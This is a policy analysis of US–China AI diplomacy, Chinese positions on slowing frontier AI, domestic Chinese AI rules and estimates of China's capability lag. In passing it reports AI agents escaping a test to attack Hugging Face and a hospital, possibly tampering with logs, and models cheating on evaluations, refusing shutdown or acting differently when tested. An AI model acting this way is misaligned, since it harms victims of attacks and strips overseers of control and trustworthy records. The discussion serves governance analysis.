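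Someone then has to respond to the alert. The US Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team run the dialogue, but neither is responsible for fixing hospital networks. In China, the alert might go to the internet regulator, the industry ministry or the Ministry of State Security, and an official might be reluctant to act on an American warning without approval from above. China has not always answered American calls. In February 2023, its defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

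A useful warning has to include where the agent is operating from, which software flaw it used, and how to shut it out. The same flaw might exist in American hospitals, or US intelligence agencies might want to keep it secret. The Chinese side would have to reveal something about the hospital's network to get further help. Each government would therefore be tempted to send less than the engineers need.

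Finally, Chinese officials would have to believe the United States when it said the attack was an accident. The attack would have come from an American company's servers, and the United States accuses Chinese companies of stealing American models. The company's logs could help show that it was an accident, if the agent had not tampered with them.

The case is harder when the model is Chinese. Many Chinese developers release their models openly, so someone in a third country could build an agent on one and lose control of it. If the agent reached a hospital in Ohio, the Chinese developer would have no logs and nothing to report. The Chinese government could truthfully say that it knew nothing, and the US government might well not believe it.

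Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI understood its own part in it. The victim may often know first. Bessent describes the channel as a way for each side to warn the other, but at the start it could be more useful as a way for the injured side to ask whether the other knows anything. The two sides could use it this way without agreeing on a threshold, as long as each has someone who answers the call and is allowed to respond.

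### Unofficial dialogues

Experts from the two countries have met privately to discuss AI for much longer than their governments have. Diplomats call such meetings track II. The participants are scholars, former officials and company staff, who can speak freely because what they say does not bind anyone. R. David Edelman, who was interviewed for Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), has taken part in a track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. The interview describes cyber and biological risks from AI as concerns the two countries share.

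Scientists have produced the most specific text. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading Western and Chinese researchers signed a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another was that no system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. The second red line would cover the hospital in Chengdu, and no text the two governments have published goes nearly as far. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist.

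These meetings have given officials ideas and a common list of dangers to start from, but official decisions are hard to trace to them. Chan values the official dialogue partly for this reason. He told a Brookings event on 6 October that a "green light from the top in China" matters because it shows Beijing wants to engage on the subject (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

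### Whether the talks can go further

Most supporters of the talks propose modest steps. Matt Sheehan said at the same event that the best near-term result may be something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He suggested that engineers compare their methods for testing for loss of control, handling models that behave differently when they detect a test, and building test environments that a model can't escape. None of this would oblige either country to slow down. Chan would start the incident channel with "selective sharing" of incidents that are already public, and expand it as trust grows.

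Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argues in Chow's report that talks let US officials learn where China is going, what has failed there and where it is vulnerable. She asks how the United States could exploit weaknesses it doesn't understand. The argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a good reason to share as little as possible in the talks.

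The doubters include people with experience of such negotiations. Chris McGuire, who worked at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees some value in the dialogue for building confidence. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control is not the right model for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would work on standards and guidelines first.

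The published record fits McGuire's view well. By the end of November the two governments had agreed in writing to exchange views and to set up a channel. Everything else, including the guardrails and the rule on military decisions, rested on spoken remarks by Trump and Bessent. Bessent, who runs the talks, also insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so he would resist any measure that reduced that lead.

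McGuire's argument is weaker against the incident channel, because neither country would have to give up any part of its position in the race to set one up. A one-page definition of an incident and a short list of people to call would go further than the two governments did in September, and would require almost nothing of either side. If they still hadn't agreed on these by the spring of 2027, that would be strong evidence that McGuire is right.

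## What China says about slowing or limiting frontier AI

China's agreements with the United States leave open whether it would accept limits on AI development itself. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help pace the industry. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. Chinese officials, state newspapers and government advisers have since commented on slowing AI development. Their answers differ, partly because people use "limits" to mean several things.

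### Four kinds of restriction

Rules on use and content govern what people may do with a model and what the model may output. A government could ban unlabelled deepfakes, or chatbot answers it considers subversive, without limiting how capable developers make their models. The Chinese state strongly supports such rules, and none of the experts who attack the American proposals objects to them.

Testing before release delays a model until someone has checked it. China already requires security assessments for many public AI services. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, wants strict safety requirements like those in aviation. Deciding who does the testing is harder, because no Chinese official has offered to let foreigners do it.

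Some of China's best-known computer scientists have signed calls to ban building or running AI systems with particular properties, such as the ability to copy themselves without permission. Gao Wen, a government adviser, has suggested restricting systems that rewrite their own goals. The government itself has proposed banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons.

Slowing or capping development would restrict all frontier models, including those that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Gao and Gong oppose it, and state newspapers have attacked the American version. The foreign ministry has avoided answering questions about it.

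Some proposals belong to more than one group. A ban on superintelligence applies to a defined class of AI, but if developers can't tell which training run will produce superintelligence, they can comply only by stopping early, so the ban also works as a cap.

### Amodei's September essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

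Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of ability, without halting training.

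Amodei treats China as both a partner and a rival in his AI slowdown plan. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He also urged Washington to keep withholding advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. He wanted stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation as well, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wrote that the United States could take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead.

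Amodei believes a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he told CBS that the hardest dilemma in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down as well. He therefore wanted the US to keep its lead over China while slowing down, and the size of that lead limits how long a US slowdown can last. From Beijing's perspective, China would be cooperating in a slowdown designed to leave it in second place.

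### How Beijing replied

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied to the essay on 14 September, complaining of fearmongering and saying that all parties should work together on AI. In the remarks the Los Angeles Times quotes, he neither accepts nor rejects a slower pace.

Some outlets reported this as a refusal. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy. But the charge about supremacy came from others. The commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan, and state newspapers said much the same.

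Guo gave a fuller answer the next day. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency PTI, quotes him as saying that because AI was developing at "incredible speed", countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, but again did not say whether AI development should slow down. Guo had good reason to be vague, with Xi due in Washington nine days later. A public refusal would have given up something China might have bargained with, while agreement would have endorsed a plan that included the chip controls.

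The Global Times accused Amodei in an editorial of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Laurie Chen's Reuters report, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI as Cold War*. The newspaper also claimed that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control". This claim assumes that AI could escape control, so it would be an odd argument from anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

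In an editorial, China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". The editorial also favoured cooperation where neither country "can manage the consequences alone", according to *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

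### The question of motive

Chinese writers had accused Anthropic of commercial motives before September. In a 4 June report on AI that builds itself, the company called on leading laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier, at a valuation near one trillion dollars. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to use as comparable OpenAI products and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's.

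The Global Times returned to the subject on 18 September in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026). Its reporters conceded that safety concerns were legitimate but argued that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power, launching models and preparing share sales.

Some Americans have the same suspicion. HK01's *AI科企巨頭齊呼籲發展減速* reports that US Vice President JD Vance said AI companies begging for regulation looked to him like a "Trojan horse". It also quotes Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist, who thinks mandatory audits could let the largest companies capture their regulator. So Chinese distrust of Anthropic's motives doesn't have to come from nationalism or indifference to safety.

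But a company can profit from a true warning. The motive is a reason to check Amodei's evidence more carefully, and anyone can do that because OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the Hugging Face attack. The Chinese articles give much more space to Anthropic's finances than to those reports.

Their better argument, which is about the plan itself, is that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said this in an interview with the Global Times, according to Stan. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, speaking to the Associated Press, asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute. Amodei would answer that the two countries can share safety methods and check each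 other's commitments without trading chips. That is possible, but it offers China very little that it doesn't already have.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that other Chinese experts saw little difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't, and believed both camps aim to contain China. This overstates how much the camps agree. Trump and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead, but only Amodei was proposing limits on American companies.

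### The Hong Kong forum

Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published essays on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and slow frontier development more generally. Amodei again rejected a complete pause and called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Both men said their companies had slowed some of their work. Faisal reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and clean up its training data.

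Two days later, Chinese experts discussed the essays at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Universities in Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore ran the event. The official account, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie 2026), covers the speeches on law and university cooperation but does not mention the dispute over pacing. The South China Morning Post reported the dispute on 3 December, and other outlets later repeated its report.

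Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount" (International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI Before It Slips Beyond Human* (2026)). In his next sentence, which Faisal quotes, he opposed restrictions that hinder development "simply because of one concern or another".

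Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao also made an exception, saying any restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed what they were designed to do or could change their own goals without human instruction. The retellings of the Hong Kong report only paraphrase this point, so the exact wording, which matters a lot here, is uncertain.

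On a narrow reading, Gao's exception covers only systems that change their own objectives while running, which no company sells on purpose. A broader reading could cover every frontier model, since developers regularly find that a new model can do things nobody designed it to do, if that counts as exceeding its design limits. Gao can't have meant this, because he was arguing against restrictions on the whole frontier. Because the exception refers to what a system "could" do, a rule based on it would have to apply before the system does any damage, so somebody would have to test for the ability.

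Gao didn't say whether "restrictions" meant a ban, a licence or closer supervision. It is also unclear whether his exception covers recursive self-improvement, since an AI might keep its own goals unchanged and still design a stronger successor that no one could control. If it does, Gao and Amodei would both restrict self-improving systems, but only Amodei would also slow other frontier AI. Gao advises the government but does not speak for it, so the exception shows what an establishment scientist feels free to propose.

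Gong Ke objected mainly to who was setting the pace of AI development. He said evidence and market forces should determine it, not powerful people with vested interests. He called AI a human-built engineering system, not an uncontrollable natural force, and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He also wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

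Regulating AI like aviation would be stricter than Gong's remarks on market forces suggest. Regulators must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet after a crash. Similar rules for AI would let the state withhold or withdraw a model. Aviation authorities don't limit how fast manufacturers improve their designs, so Gong can support the comparison and still oppose pacing. But unlike an airliner still in the factory, an AI system can do harm before release, as happened when the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

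The moderator, Xue Lan, heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance. DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* says he thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun and prefers continuous attention to how models behave over slowing development. He warned, however, that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If Xue is right, Gao's exception is hard to apply, because regulators can't restrict only the systems that rewrite their goals if nobody can identify them beforehand. Regulators would have to test earlier in development or slow development by leaving a wide margin.

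### What China restricts at home

Chinese developers work under more binding AI rules than American ones, but few of those rules were written with loss of control in mind.

| Measure | Legal force | Loss of control | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | No | Yes, a central purpose |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance | Yes, with growing attention | Yes |
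| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Yes | Not a main subject |
| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once adopted | Likely | Unclear |
| State security minister's article, September 2026 | None | A minor theme | Yes |
| General AI law | Binding if passed | Undecided | Undecided |

China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. They forbid content that endangers state power or national unity and require services to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so they do not limit how powerful a model it may train for internal use. This gap matters for an agreement on frontier AI because developers are likely to use their most capable systems internally first.

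China discusses loss of control mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee issued the first version in September 2024 (Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024)). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The third version, drafted with guidance from the internet regulator, came out on 14 September 2026, the same day as Guo's first reply (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). The committee has published a version every September, so the third was not a response to Amodei.

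The TC260 committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) nevertheless raises his main worry. Its preface says that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. The preface calls for "attention and vigilance", but a few pages later the framework makes promoting innovation and development the "first priority". It responds to the worry with better safeguards and does not suggest a slower pace.

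OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes case studies of models that cheated on evaluations or refused commands to shut down. The framework also lists threats to the state's ideology, damage to cultural diversity and the strain AI puts on climate targets. It classes supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. Chinese negotiators could use this list in the talks with Washington to present the removal of chip controls as a safety measure.

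An appendix says that each AI agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person should approve high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. These are sensible precautions against the kind of escape that happened in July, and none of them makes a model less capable.

Companies don't have to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law told state television that regulators can still measure them against it (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). This gives it some force, because Chinese companies try to anticipate what officials want. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the July conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather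 than as a research priority of their own. If so, they will probably do little on safety beyond what regulators check.

Other measures are moving towards firmer duties. In May the internet regulator, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, drawing on Reuters, reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour, and that users should keep the final say. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, urged vigilance against frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

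State security minister Chen Yixin worries more about foreigners controlling powerful AI than about humans losing control of it. In his September article, he described American models such as Mythos as a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure and also warned of propaganda and spying.

China has no general AI law. According to the Free Press Journal, Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one, which would build on its existing rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Those rules cover use and content, so a law that only consolidated them would not limit frontier development.

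### Scientists who have asked for more

Several Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. In March 2023 an American campaign group published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Communications Today reported that several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported it. Two months later Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu and leads an AI institute at Tsinghua. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, briefed the UN Security Council on AI that July.

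The red lines that Andrew Yao and others signed in Beijing in March 2024 were more precise. They forbade AI to copy or improve itself without human approval, to unduly increase its own power, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to consistently mislead its makers about whether it could cross the other lines. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, co-hosted the meeting. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, logogram profiles the academy's chairman, Huang Tiejun, and other scientists, and argues that these experts have strongly influenced how interested Chinese readers see AI risk.

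The red lines permit an AI to improve itself if people approve and help, so a company could approve each step and move as fast as before. Amodei's proposed speed limit is stricter in this respect.

Yao and Zhang also signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which could last for decades because it would be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably.

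Yao is highly regarded in Beijing. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xi sent him a letter of praise in 2024. His signature is good evidence that a Chinese scientist can call for a ban on superintelligence and keep his standing, but much weaker evidence that the leadership agrees, since the government has never adopted the statement. The state may tolerate such calls because they do it no harm, or because they give Chinese experts credibility abroad.

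### Doubt about the danger, or distrust of the proposer

Beijing may be unenthusiastic about slowing down because it doubts that AI is dangerous enough to justify it. Gong's description of AI as ordinary engineering fits this view, and so do the government's economic plans. In January 2026 Gong said that the "AI Plus" plan is more about spreading AI through the economy than building human-level AI, with a target of over 90 per cent uptake of AI agents by 2030 (Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026)). The government would be unlikely to set that target if it feared agents.

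However, officials have acknowledged the danger so often and so specifically that it is implausible that they simply don't believe in it. The standards committee has written about self-improving AI, and the internet regulator has written about models that break out of their test environments. Both were addressing Chinese companies, so they were probably not just trying to impress foreigners. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

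The other explanation is that Beijing accepts the danger but distrusts the people proposing the remedy. The replies to Amodei support this, since most attack his motives and the chip controls. Chen Qingrui (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that some Chinese experts argued no "winner" of the AI race could escape its risks. Rebecca Arcesati, quoted by HK01, says trust between China and the US is so low that neither has much reason to limit its own industry unless the other does so first.

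Distrust explains the tone of September better than it explains Beijing's longer silence, since China could have proposed its own slowdown without any chip controls and hasn't. This may be because officials see no need to slow down, whoever asks. Their own documents treat loss of control as a problem that testing, permissions and emergency plans can handle. In more than two and a half years, the government has not adopted the Beijing red lines, even though they came from a Chinese-hosted meeting, were signed by China's most honoured computer scientist and have no clause about chips.

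## How being behind the United States changes what a limit is worth to China

A limit on frontier AI would affect China and the United States differently because China would start from behind. Some limits would let Chinese developers catch up, while others would hold them where they are. The stakes depend on the size of the lag, and published estimates range from about four to nine months.

### How far behind China is

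The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research institute whose Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On hacking tasks, it matched an Anthropic model from February 2026, a lag of four months. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

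*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared hacking ability alone. It found that the same two Chinese models, which are open-weight (openly released), performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 seemed to end the lag. It beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of coding ability, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as a turning point. A week later the British and American governments' AI institutes published their first results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest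 American models completed 28.5. When the testers asked for working attacks on 41 flaws in browser software, the strongest American models gained full control of the target about 20 times and Kimi K3 never did. By mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in a general ranking as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

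The latest overview, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November), cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. It also forecasts that the lag could reach nine months as chips and distillation become harder to access.

### Why the measures disagree

Other reports put China almost level with the United States. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best US and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea put the gap at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported his figure as the lowest on record.

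Lea's percentage comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. A percentage like this is a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time, because strong models bunch together near the top of an easy test. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. The model scored 91.4 per cent against 92.9 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 41.7 against 80.1 on a test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI wrote the software test and keeps it private, so developers can't train their models on the answers.

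Developers also report better results than outsiders find. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI, using some private tests, put it eight months behind. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to stay ahead, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it has a political agenda. The article notes that CAISI found the lag growing, while an independent index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. CAISI also tested American models with some safeguards switched off, which makes them stronger than the versions customers can use. But CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup, so a simple testing error is unlikely.

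Part of the disagreement comes from how analysts convert scores into months of lag. Scores jump when new models are released, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Suppose the weaker American model came out in January, the stronger in April and the Chinese one in September. The lag is eight months counting from the weaker American model and five counting from the stronger one. The AI commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines.

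Epoch AI's own figures show the same difficulty, since the gap they describe can reasonably be put at four months or at seven. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and eight points. It also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The two estimates may differ because progress sped up in 2026, or because the frontier jumped shortly before some of the comparisons.

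None of these figures include models that companies use only internally, so the true lag could be longer or shorter. Six to eight months is a reasonable working range for the lag in general ability.

### Chips, money and rented data centres

The shortage of advanced chips is the most obvious cause of the lag. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform two quadrillion operations a second at low precision, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform 50 quadrillion when running a model. Nvidia's chip also has twice the memory and moves data about five times as fast. These are peak figures for single chips. Chinese companies can partly make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together.

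That takes a lot of electricity, and China generates about twice as much as the United States. But Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at the research institute GovAI, argues that China is limited by its supply of advanced chips and memory, which extra power cannot replace. The shortage also leaves researchers at Chinese laboratories with less computing time for trying new ideas, and they earn roughly an eighth of what American laboratories pay.

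Many Chinese companies got around the ban on buying advanced chips by renting them in other countries. The US rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, and anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to such a centre now needs a licence (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Chips already installed can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

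The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed about 3.6 × 10²⁴ calculations to train its V3.1 model. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take four and a half months to do that. They would take more than 50 years to train xAI's Grok 4, which used 5 × 10²⁶ calculations on Epoch's more speculative estimate. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to train a 2025-style DeepSeek model slowly, but not nearly enough for the largest American training runs.

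The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so its full effect won't be visible before 2027. An early sign is a Reuters report, cited by Tom's Hardware, that Z.ai has delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips.

The other obvious difference is that American AI companies have more money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global. That figure excludes state funding, which matters more in China, but Chinese AI companies are also much smaller. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, and DeepSeek ended that year with about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Lea expects a price war among more than 1,100 Chinese language models to keep the industry unprofitable until 2030.

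He also thinks China's gains raise doubts about the usefulness of the export controls. Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the frontier despite the controls. But nobody knows how short the lag would be if they could buy all the chips they wanted, so a steady lag is weak evidence that the controls have failed.

### How much distillation matters

Distillation makes up for some of China's shortage of chips, because it lets a developer skip part of the costly work of finding out what good answers look like. The accusation by US security agencies and China's denial don't establish how much of China's progress comes from distillation, and no public study has measured the share.

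The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than its other scores would predict. If the American models refused to write attacks for ordinary customers, anyone copying their answers could collect a lot of good code but very few attacks. But training mainly to do well on public tests would also produce an uneven model, so the pattern doesn't prove that Moonshot copied anyone.

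American companies are making their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning a model writes out before answering, which is especially useful for training another model. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the change. If China's lag grows over the next few months, the cause will be hard to identify, because its access to chips and to American models' answers shrank at the same time.

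### Four limits compared

Suppose China is six months behind and the frontier rises by 15 index points a year, so the gap is 7.5 points. Assume also that both countries would progress at the same speed without a limit, and that both keep to the agreement.

If both countries freeze development today, the gap stays at 7.5 points until the freeze ends. If they instead cap models at the level of today's best American model, American developers have to stop while Chinese developers continue, and China catches up in six months.

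If both countries halve their speed, the gap stays at 7.5 points, but each now needs a year to gain that much, so China's lag grows from six months to 12. If only the United States halves its speed, China closes the gap by 7.5 points a year and catches up after 12 months.

The table repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's average lag and with CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, using Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for both.

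| Limit | Example: 6 months behind, 15 points a year | Epoch AI's lag: 7 months, 14 points a year | CAISI's lag: 8 months, 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze today | Gap stays at 7.5 points | Gap stays at 8.2 points | Gap stays at 9.3 points |
| Ceiling at the present US level | Level after 6 months | Level after 7 months | Level after 8 months |
| Both halve their speed | Lag grows to 12 months | Lag grows to 14 months | Lag grows to 16 months |
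| Only the US halves its speed | Level after 12 months | Level after 14 months | Level after 16 months |

The speed of progress changes the gap in points but not the results in months. If China is L months behind and a limit cuts speed to a fraction k of normal, a limit on both countries lengthens the lag to L/k months, while a limit on the United States alone lets China catch up after L/(1 − k) months. A government deciding whether to accept a limit therefore has more need of a good estimate of the lag than of a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

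China should prefer the ceiling, and the United States should prefer the freeze or the equal slowdown. An equal slowdown doubles the time during which American models can do things that Chinese ones can't. If an American model became able to find a new kind of software flaw, China might wait a year instead of six months for its own model that could find and repair that flaw.

### When China's speed depends on America's

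The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down. This is doubtful, because Chinese developers can distill American models and learn from published American research. Suppose half of China's progress comes from its own work and half follows the American pace. If the United States alone halved its speed, China would slow from 15 points a year to 11.25. It would then close the gap by only 3.75 points a year and need 24 months to catch up. If all of its progress followed the American pace, it would never catch up.

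The ceiling is still better for China even then. American progress would stop, but China could keep learning from existing American models until it caught up with them.

The other doubtful assumption is that the gap would hold steady without a limit. Amodei says AI has begun to speed up work on its successors, and American companies have stronger models and more chips for this work. If the American pace rose to 20 points a year while China's stayed at 15, the gap would grow from 7.5 points to 12.5 within a year. An equal slowdown that kept the gap at 7.5 points would leave China better off than that. Almost any limit should therefore look more attractive to Beijing the more seriously it takes recursive self-improvement.

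### Why China has not proposed a ceiling

China has never proposed a ceiling on frontier AI, although it seems to have the most to gain from one. No Chinese official has publicly explained why it hasn't, so any explanation is an inference.

American chip controls might cancel much of a ceiling's benefit to China. Both countries would have equally capable models, but the United States could run many more copies of them and could advance faster if the agreement collapsed. Lizzi C. Lee, the Asia Society analyst, told the Associated Press that each country wants "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them", according to the Los Angeles Times. A ceiling would leave the American chokepoint on chips in place. That would be a good reason for China to demand chips in return for accepting a ceiling, but it doesn't explain why China has not proposed that exchange.

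A ceiling at the American level would do little harm to China's economy at first, even though economic growth may be China's first priority, as its policy documents suggest. Chinese developers would still have six to eight months of progress to make before reaching the ceiling, and most businesses don't need the best model. An economy needs cheap, good models to use AI widely, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven tests. The economic harm would come later, if the ceiling stayed in place after China had reached it.

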